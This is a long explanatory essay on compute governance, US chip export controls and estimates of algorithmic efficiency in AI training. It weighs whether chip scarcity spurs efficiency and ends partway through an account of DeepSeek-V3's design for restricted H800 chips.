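# Compute scarcity, algorithmic efficiency and compute governance

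## Computing power, efficient algorithms and oversight: the background

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most capable systems need a lot of it, and it comes from physical chips made by a handful of companies, so governments have used it to control AI development. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. The European Union places extra obligations on developers of models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Researchers have proposed treaties that would cap the compute a developer may use. Such policies are called compute governance.

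Controls on compute all depend on a link between the compute a developer has and what its models can do. That link keeps shifting because better methods let developers reach the same result with less compute. Some observers think the controls speed this up, because engineers with fewer chips will learn to do more with them. If so, the controls partly defeat their own purpose. If methods would have improved just as fast anyway, the controls still become less effective over time, but the chip shortage isn't the cause.

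### What compute is and where it goes

AI models run on specialised chips that do many calculations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Researchers measure compute either in operations or in hardware. They count operations in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A large training run takes 10^25 FLOPs or more. They measure hardware by the number of chips, or by how many operations per second the chips can do together.

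Training produces a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights. An algorithm feeds the model examples, measures its errors and changes the weights to reduce them. The first stage uses the most compute and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute for one leading training run cost about $500 million and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

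Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users can take more compute in total than training did. Inference matters more with recent "reasoning" models, which use extra compute on intermediate steps before answering and so do better on hard problems. Training compute alone therefore doesn't fully account for their capabilities.

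Developers also use compute for research. Before a final training run, they test ideas on smaller models, and many of the ideas fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development. A chip shortage therefore affects the search for better methods as well as the size of the final model.

### Why compute can be governed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other things AI development needs, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published, anyone can copy them for almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object, so only one company can use it at a time, and whoever holds it can shut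 others out.

Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, which were among the leading AI chips of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and power connections. Chips are easy to count as well, and their speeds are known, so a regulator who knows what a cluster contains can work out how large a training run it could support.

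Withholding compute is practical because a government with influence over a few firms can affect the whole world's chip supply. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC uses to print circuit patterns. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs.

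Compute governance would be of little use if compute had little effect on capability. The evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, which show that a model's error falls smoothly and predictably as training compute, data and model size grow. Developers have acted on this finding, and the training compute of notable systems grew by a factor of about 350 million in the 13 years to 2023.

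Governing AI through compute has weak points. A satellite image of a data centre does not show what runs inside it. Some specialised models with possible uses in weapons need little compute; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Ansari also lists gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to compute governance.

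### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. To put better methods and bigger training runs on one scale, researchers speak of effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the training compute in FLOP. A is the gain in efficiency from better methods since a reference date, when A equals 1. If A is 4, a developer needs only a quarter of the compute it would have needed on that date.

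Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the reference date, and A later reaches 4. A developer then trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. Its effective compute is 4 × 5 × 10^24 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The law does not cover this model, although it is about as capable as one that would have needed twice the threshold at the reference date.

The same formula shows the effect of a compute shortage. Suppose a rival uses the same methods but has four times as much compute, 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its effective compute is 8 × 10^25, so the smaller developer would have to raise its own A from 4 to 16 to match it. If the smaller developer does this and publishes the method, the rival can adopt it too, which would restore the fourfold gap.

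A single value for A can be misleading because some methods are scale-dependent improvements, meaning that their gain grows with the size of the training run. A developer whose chips allow only small runs benefits less from these methods, so an A measured on large runs will overstate what that developer can do.

### Who benefits when methods improve

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) worked out the consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Their "compute efficiency" is broader than A because it also covers cheaper hardware. A developer invests i dollars, hardware turns the money into a compute budget b = f_h(i), and algorithms turn the budget into performance p = f_a(b). Both functions improve over time. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

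Such improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, and this helps the developers with the most compute as much as anyone. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three kinds of developer and an unspecified "Capability X". With invented numbers, and assuming that X needs an effective compute of 10^26, their example looks like this:

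| Efficiency gain A | Large investor, C = 5 × 10^25 | Mid-sized company, C = 5 × 10^24 | University group, C = 5 × 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 |
| 2 | 10^26 (reaches X) | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 20 | 10^27 | 10^26 (reaches X) | 10^24 |
| 2,000 | 10^29 | 10^28 | 10^26 (reaches X) |

Every developer eventually reaches a given level of capability, but by the time a university group does, a large investor is a thousand times past it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first among the largest users of compute, and that overseeing those users can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Oversight cannot stop these capabilities from later spreading to developers too small for a regulator to watch.

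The simple version assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers learn of new methods at once, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and have become secretive about their methods, and both changes widen their lead. Publishing a model's weights narrows the lead, because people who could never have paid for the training can then use the model. A ceiling on useful performance also lets latecomers catch up. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute can barely improve it.

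### US chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The best-known attempt to make compute scarce is the American system of export controls, which requires a licence for the sale of advanced chips to China. It grew in steps:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, restricted sales to China of chips above set performance limits and of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then developed the H800, a version for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits.
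- October 2023: the bureau closed loopholes in the first rule. The new limits covered the H800 as well, and Nvidia turned to a less powerful chip, the H20.
- December 2024: another round of rules restricted more of the tools for making chips.
- April 2025: the government required licences for the H20 too. Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of stock. The government began to approve H20 sales again that summer.

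These rules never cut Chinese developers off completely. Companies stockpiled chips before the deadlines. They could also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the export controls do not prevent, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) mentions smuggling as another possible source. The constraint was therefore partial, and it changed over time. A laboratory that bought H800s in early 2023 had to cope with slow connections between chips. One buying in 2025 had trouble getting enough useful chips of any kind, and would have looked for different ways to improve efficiency.

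### The scarcity hypothesis

The scarcity hypothesis is that a shortage of compute makes developers find efficiency gains they would otherwise have found later or not at all. Its standard example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* presents DeepSeek as a case of "countering restrictions with innovation". It says the company reportedly used a few thousand H800s and made up for their limited bandwidth, the rate at which they move data, with better ways of dividing the work among them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that hardware limits "forced" Chinese developers to pioneer efficient approaches.

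In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, the change is "itself a spur to invention", particularly invention that economises on that input. Economists call this induced innovation. Historians have used it to explain why the spinning jenny, a labour-saving machine, spread quickly in eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high, and slowly in France and India.

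Hicks distinguished inventions induced by price changes from autonomous ones, which would have happened regardless of prices. He noted that some induced inventions would have been profitable even before the price change, had anyone known of them. Efficient training methods are often like this, since they also benefit laboratories with plenty of chips. The fact that everyone adopts a method therefore doesn't show whether scarcity produced it.

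Scarcity also does not always encourage invention. Acemoglu (2010) shows in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that the effect of scarce labour depends on how new technology changes the value of an extra worker. Scarce labour encourages technological advance if better technology makes an extra worker less valuable, but discourages it if better technology makes an extra worker more valuable, because there are fewer workers to use the technology. Most standard models of economic growth assume that better technology makes an extra worker more valuable.

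Acemoglu wrote about labour, but the condition has a simple analogue for compute. Let V(E) be the value a developer gets from effective compute, E = A × C. One more FLOP is then worth A × V′(A × C), where V′ is the slope of V. Suppose that every tenfold increase in E adds the same value, so that V is the logarithm of E. An extra FLOP is then worth 1/C, which does not depend on A, so scarcity neither encourages nor discourages the search for better methods. If value levels off faster than the logarithm, perhaps because the developer only wants to match an existing model, better methods make extra compute worth less, and scarcity encourages the search for them. If value climbs faster, because the very best model takes most of the market, scarcity discourages it. Scarcity may well therefore encourage this search at a laboratory trying to catch up and discourage it at one trying to lead.

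### The rival prediction

A more direct reason to doubt the hypothesis is that researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, which need compute. On this view, a laboratory short of chips tests fewer ideas, tests them on smaller models, and falls behind in efficiency as well as scale.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it takes to develop algorithmic innovations. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how many operations and how much hardware each one required. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a tiny amount by present standards. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, though some of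 these needed many chips at once to test. Capping compute at the total used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

This evidence weakens the rival prediction but does not refute it. The count omits failed experiments, because the papers report the ones that worked, and it omits later tests at larger scale. Requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a non-negligible amount of compute, operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The figures do not support the scarcity hypothesis either, because they come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett says the figures do not account for how researchers would adapt to a shortage, though he thinks it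 plausible that strict caps would steer them toward ideas that take less compute to develop.

### What would count as evidence

An efficient model from a laboratory under export controls is consistent with both the scarcity hypothesis and ordinary progress. Four pieces of evidence would help distinguish between these explanations.

1. The gain goes beyond the existing trend. Barnett uses a figure of about threefold a year for the fall in compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, a laboratory that matches a year-old model with a third of the compute has only kept pace.
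2. Developers who were short of compute made the gain. If well-supplied laboratories found something similar at about the same time, the shortage was not necessary.
3. They did not borrow it. A developer can take methods from published papers, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Its own costs fall, but someone else paid for the discovery.
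4. The gain saves the resource that was scarce. When chips have slow connections, a method that reduces traffic between them fits the hypothesis well. Better training data would help any laboratory and fits it less well.

A gain could meet all four conditions and still be due more to an unusually good team than to a shortage. This is hard to rule out because no one can observe what the same company would have done with more chips. A gain that fails one condition could also still result from scarcity. For example, a shortage might lead a developer to adopt another group's method years sooner than it otherwise would have.

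The broadest evidence so far concerns research topics. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the October 2022 controls, China's relative research emphasis moved toward subjects that save compute, including compression, cheaper inference, and fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. The shift happened in the constrained country and mostly in the direction expected if scarcity encourages efficiency. But paper counts measure attention, and they cannot show that the work exceeded the trend or that the ideas began in China. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and there is another possible cause. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the first controls, and Chinese companies that wanted to offer similar products had a commercial reason to make models cheap to run, regardless of the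 controls.

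## How fast algorithms have improved: estimates from 2012 to 2026

Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance run from about 1.6× to 60× a year. The most familiar is the threefold yearly fall that Barnett used. The range matters for the scarcity hypothesis because a model that matches a year-old one with a tenth of the compute easily beats a 3× trend but only keeps pace with a 10× one.

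### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the least training compute that had reached it by each date, and draw a line through those points. For example, by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute (cited in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024). Over seven years, that is an improvement of 44^(1/7), or about 1.7×, a year.

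Drawing lines needs few assumptions, but it uses only the record-setting models, rarely more than a handful at any one level. Two records set close together in time can produce an absurdly steep slope. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, over a year. More likely, Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed.

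The alternative is to assume a formula that links capability to compute and time, and fit it to many models at once. A simple version is

S = k × ln C + b

In the equation S = k ln C + b, S is a capability score, C is training compute, the slope k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can get the same score with k ln C lower by Δb, which means dividing C by e^(Δb/k). That factor is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

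In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this formula. They put 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. To find k, they needed families of models that differed in compute but not in methods or data, and they had enough information on three, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, excluding those they knew to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a rate of e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77, or about 6× a year.

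The estimate of k is the weak point because it relies on only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of about 4×, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a rate of about 20×. The rate is higher with a smaller k because less of the improvement is attributed to compute and more to better methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1× to 50×.

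### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The historical baseline is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next piece of text in three standard collections. They used a scaling law based on the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the amount of training text, and let each parameter and each word of training text count for more each year, at constant rates estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so the two rates add up to a rate for compute.

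*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* tested about 90 versions of its formula and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is an improvement of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×. The 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months gives rates of 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for its range of 2× to 6×. The 3× figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where developers have recently made much of their progress.

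Aaron Scher's estimate from December 2025 is much higher. Scher combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with an index that averages ten benchmarks, using models from March 2023 to September 2025. For each of a dozen index levels, Scher drew a line through the record lows in compute. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average weighted towards levels with more data was nearly 60×. Scher's overall judgement, which Epoch AI lists beside the median, was 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

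These numbers measure how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Matching an existing capability is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs.

One critic objected that inefficient models drove the result. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were reputed to have used more compute than their capabilities required, which would exaggerate the efficiency gains of later models that matched them. When Scher excluded them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell only to 44×. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable, because the slopes for individual capability levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. Their forecasts were still fairly close. For one recent capability level, Scher expected the compute needed to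 fall 20× over the following year, and the critic expected it to fall about 13×.

Anson Ho, who also led the two studies above, surveyed this literature for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess, counting post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. Ho called the evidence shoddy and expected the guess to change. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, one for inference and three for training, into a rate of about 2.5×, and noted that published figures still differ by an order of magnitude.

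### When compute and quality move together

The 2024 baseline is noisy, but a more basic problem is that its formula assumes every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that the estimate is biased if laboratories with better methods choose systematically larger or smaller training runs.

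The direction of the error depends on how much data laboratories with better methods choose to use. If they use more than others, the formula attributes the effect of their methods to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less, because their methods get good results with less data, it overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93 percent.

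Some evidence suggests that the baseline is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the exponent on data at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their historical models. The growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

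The scarcity hypothesis implies a bias of this kind. If laboratories with fewer chips develop better methods, compute is negatively correlated with the quality of methods, and studies that ignore this correlation will overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers can avoid the problem by retraining old and new designs under the same conditions, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM (a network that reads text one step at a time), reduced it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after including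 published estimates for changes they did not test, the total was below 100×, whereas the baseline study implies 22,000× for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the gap may come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage widened as compute grew. In the first version of their results, which Epoch AI quotes, the advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The revised version gives 7.9× and 29× for a similar comparison.

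A rough calculation shows that a small error in the slope makes a large difference to the extrapolated gain. Between the two points in the first version, compute grew 30-fold and the gain grew about 4.1-fold. If the gain follows a power of compute, the slope on a log-log plot is ln 4.1 / ln 30, or about 0.42. Extending the line to 10^23 FLOP, a large run for 2023, multiplies the gain by another 500 or so, to roughly 14,000×. With a slope of 0.3, the gain would be only about 2,400×.

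Gundlach and colleagues now put the total at 3,360× for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which averages 2.1× a year. Two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale:

- The move from the LSTM to the early transformer contributed 352×.
- A better split of compute between model size and training text contributed 3.7×. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured large models, until the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 showed that they should use more text. The mistake cost little in small runs and more in large ones.

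All the improvements that did not depend on scale contributed 2.6×.

The first version of the paper extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23 FLOP, and the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI attributes the small scale to the project's lack of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the improvement when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in slopes by 25 percent.

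If the finding holds, a yearly rate is a misleading summary of algorithmic progress. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer and developers had only trained bigger transformers. Algorithmic efficiency would still have risen every year relative to the LSTM, but it would have stayed the same relative to the first transformer.

Scale dependence also makes a shortage of compute a greater disadvantage. If one laboratory has a tenth of another's compute, the gap in effective compute is tenfold while both use LSTMs. Once both switch to transformers, the gap grows to 10^1.42, or about 26-fold in LSTM terms, using the exponent of 0.42 from above. Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent improvements may look unremarkable in small tests, so a laboratory that can run only small tests may never notice them. This supports the rival prediction that scarcity slows the discovery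 of better methods.

Compute scarcity might still change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless without the compute to exploit them. It suggests that under a long-term compute constraint, developers might instead find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record cannot rule this out, because frontier compute grew throughout the period it covers.

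### Better data

"Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word for these gains. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of them came from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that they filter, rewrite or generate with other models, and they choose it to suit the tasks they care about. Millidge also saw signs that changes to model design were starting to matter more, citing examples such as DeepSeek's more compact form of attention (the mechanism that relates words in a text to one another).

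Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe and one public training text dataset, then trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

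Updating both at once gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, well below the 44× that comes from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7×. Small models probably exaggerate the value of data too. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, while a large one can still learn from mediocre text. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to model design made very large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, and a small experiment does not measure that benefit.

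Their result conflicts less with that of Gundlach and colleagues than it first seems. Their experiment starts from the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest gain in the LSTM comparison. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. It is quite possible that one design change was the main source of progress in the 2010s and that data has been the main source since.

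Byrnes (2026), in *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress*, reaches a similar view from a different example. In 2019 GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. A small open project called nanochat now matches it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware explains 6× of this, better learning algorithms 5×, engineering for particular chips 2.5× and better data 8×. Excluding hardware, the improvement is 100× over seven years, or about 1.9× a year.

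| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 existing models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 existing models on a common capability scale | about 6× |
| Scher, 2025 | Record-low compute at fixed capability levels, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained models, extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
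| Patel and Han | Retrained models and data, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |

The retraining experiments give the lowest rates, partly because they leave out real sources of compute savings, such as reinforcement learning and private data. But the higher estimates include some savings that only look like efficiency. For example, the usual accounting for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the training compute.

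### Differences between developers

A single trend also hides large differences between companies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured them in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release period and developer. They left out reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute those models use when answering.

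Progress shared by all developers multiplied compute efficiency by 7.5 between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025). The midpoints are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.4× a year, close to the historical baseline. Differences between developers were larger, up to 61×. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th.

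These differences mattered much less at the frontier. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models, and the compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Efficiency mattered more for models below the frontier. The least compute that a major developer used to reach a score of 15 percent, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included.

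The sample includes three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, 01.AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. Mertens and colleagues publish regression coefficients that allow a comparison with American companies. Each factor below is the developer's efficiency relative to a group of small developers.

| Developer | Country | Efficiency factor | Clearly above 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US | 61 | yes |
| Microsoft | US | 60.5 | yes |
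| 01.AI | China | 23 | yes |
| xAI | US | 13 | no |
| OpenAI | US | 10 | no |
| Anthropic | US | 8.7 | no |
| Qwen | China | 7.0 | yes |
| Google | US | 6.2 | yes |
| Meta | US | 4.8 | weakly |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 | no |

The efficiency ranking does not follow developers' access to chips. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had plenty of chips, are the two most efficient developers, and DeepSeek comes last. Mertens and colleagues found a hint that developers of smaller models are more efficient, but it was not statistically significant.

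The ranking is a poor guide to the skill of any one company, though. Distillation from teacher models raises a company's developer effect, and the compute figures for large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates. The ranking also changes with model size. In a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' models, DeepSeek is level with Google, ahead of Meta, and behind OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Chinese developers do not stand out there either. A company-wide average can hide an exceptional model, so these results do not show how DeepSeek-V3 compares with the trend.

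### Whether the chip controls changed the pace

If scarcity speeds up the search for efficiency, progress should have accelerated after export controls began in October 2022, especially in China. Most of these studies cannot show whether it did. The 2024 baseline assumes a constant rate of progress and has about a year of data after the controls began. The earliest models in Scher's study date from March 2023, and those in Mertens and colleagues' study from October 2022, so neither covers the period before the controls.

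Ho and colleagues searched their 2025 capability scale for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 points. This is weak support for the scarcity hypothesis. The change came 18 months after the first controls, and the scale measures capability, which also rises with bigger training runs. The increase fell just short of their twofold threshold for an acceleration, and their procedure wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none. From October 2024, every model that set a new record was a reasoning model from a company under no chip restrictions, such as OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

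The coefficients from Mertens and colleagues show another possible break. Nearly all the shared progress in their data appears between the first period and the second, which began in October 2023, just as the United States tightened its rules. The shared level then stayed flat. But developers would have begun work on many of the second-period models before the new rules, and the figure pools Chinese and American developers. Jin and colleagues found that research in China turned toward compute-saving topics, but these efficiency figures show no corresponding change.

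A better test would compare the change in efficiency at Chinese laboratories after October 2022 with the change at American laboratories over the same years. Researchers would need several models from each developer from before and after that date, with known training compute and scores on the same tests. Models from before the date are a particular problem, because releases were so infrequent that Mertens and colleagues started their sample in late 2022. The compute figures would have to include post-training and any teacher model. The sample would also need models of several sizes from each developer, so that researchers could distinguish methods that help at every scale from those that help only in large training runs.

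Whitfill suggests looking for an outside event that changed laboratories' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms. Export controls might be such an event, but only if the scarcity hypothesis is false. If the chip shortage led Chinese laboratories to improve their methods, the controls changed both compute and algorithms. The test would also need a record of how many useful chips each laboratory had, because stockpiles and rented chips reduced the effect of the controls by different amounts.

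Even good data could fail to show a real effect of compute shortages. If American laboratories quickly adopt a method that Chinese laboratories developed because of a shortage, the difference between the two groups disappears. To detect the effect, researchers would have to trace individual methods to the laboratory that found them and the constraint it faced. This is possible for DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek documented the model's design in unusual detail.

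## DeepSeek-V3: a model designed around restricted chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek, owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released the language model DeepSeek-V3. Its test scores were close to those of two leading American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips at a cost of about $5.6 million. Some of V3's engineering makes most sense on restricted chips, but most of its savings had other sources. Many commentators nonetheless concluded that export controls had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

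### The H800

The export rule of October 2022 covered a chip only if it passed both of two limits. According to *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), these were a processing score of 4,800 (trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operand) and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Fortune (2023) reports that the White House targeted link speed because chips with fast links are especially suited to being networked together. A chip that was very fast at arithmetic could still be exported if its links were slow enough.

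Nvidia therefore slowed NVLink, the connection between chips in a server, from 900 GB/s on the H100 to 400 GB/s on the H800. It also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but developers don't need for training language models. The lower-precision arithmetic they do need is as fast on the H800 as on the H100.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why officials left this gap. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. They did not know that it could alter finished chips by blowing tiny fuses, as it did to turn the older A100 into a legal version, the A800. The H800 took only minor re-engineering. The government closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, so that arithmetic speed alone could bring a chip under the controls.

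DeepSeek was also short of chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by its engineers (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), reports that the company's network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek had reason to do less arithmetic because it had few chips, and to move less data because the links between them were slow.

The rule did not slow the connections between servers. DeepSeek put eight H800s in each server and gave each chip a network card that carries 50 GB/s in each direction, the same speed as the cards in Nvidia's own H100 servers. Even after the cut, NVLink on the H800 carries 200 GB/s in each direction, about four times the speed of the network between servers.

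### Mixture of experts

A standard, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model instead has many small sub-networks in each layer, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers work this way. Each of these layers has one expert that processes every token and 256 others. A component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the top eight, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

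The design reduces the amount of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. But V3 needs more memory, because the chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters, and much more communication, because a token's eight experts may be on eight different chips. The design therefore suits a laboratory with few chips, but it is an odd choice for one whose main problem is slow links between chips. Any developer that pays for computing has a reason to use it, whether or not its chips are restricted.

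The router may overuse a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's solution, which adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After every training step, DeepSeek lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The weights on the experts' outputs still come from the original scores. This method does not depend on the H800.

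A second adjustment concerns the links between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over eight servers but let each token go to at most four of them. A token crosses the slow network between servers once for each server it goes to, and NVLink then passes it to the right chips inside. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers. Zhao and colleagues present it as a way of coping with the H800. However, a laboratory with unrestricted chips could have used it too, because the method relies on NVLink being faster than the network, and the difference is even greater on an H100.

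### Multi-head latent attention

When a model writes text, each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. With long documents, these can fill a chip's memory, and the chip then spends more time reading them than calculating.

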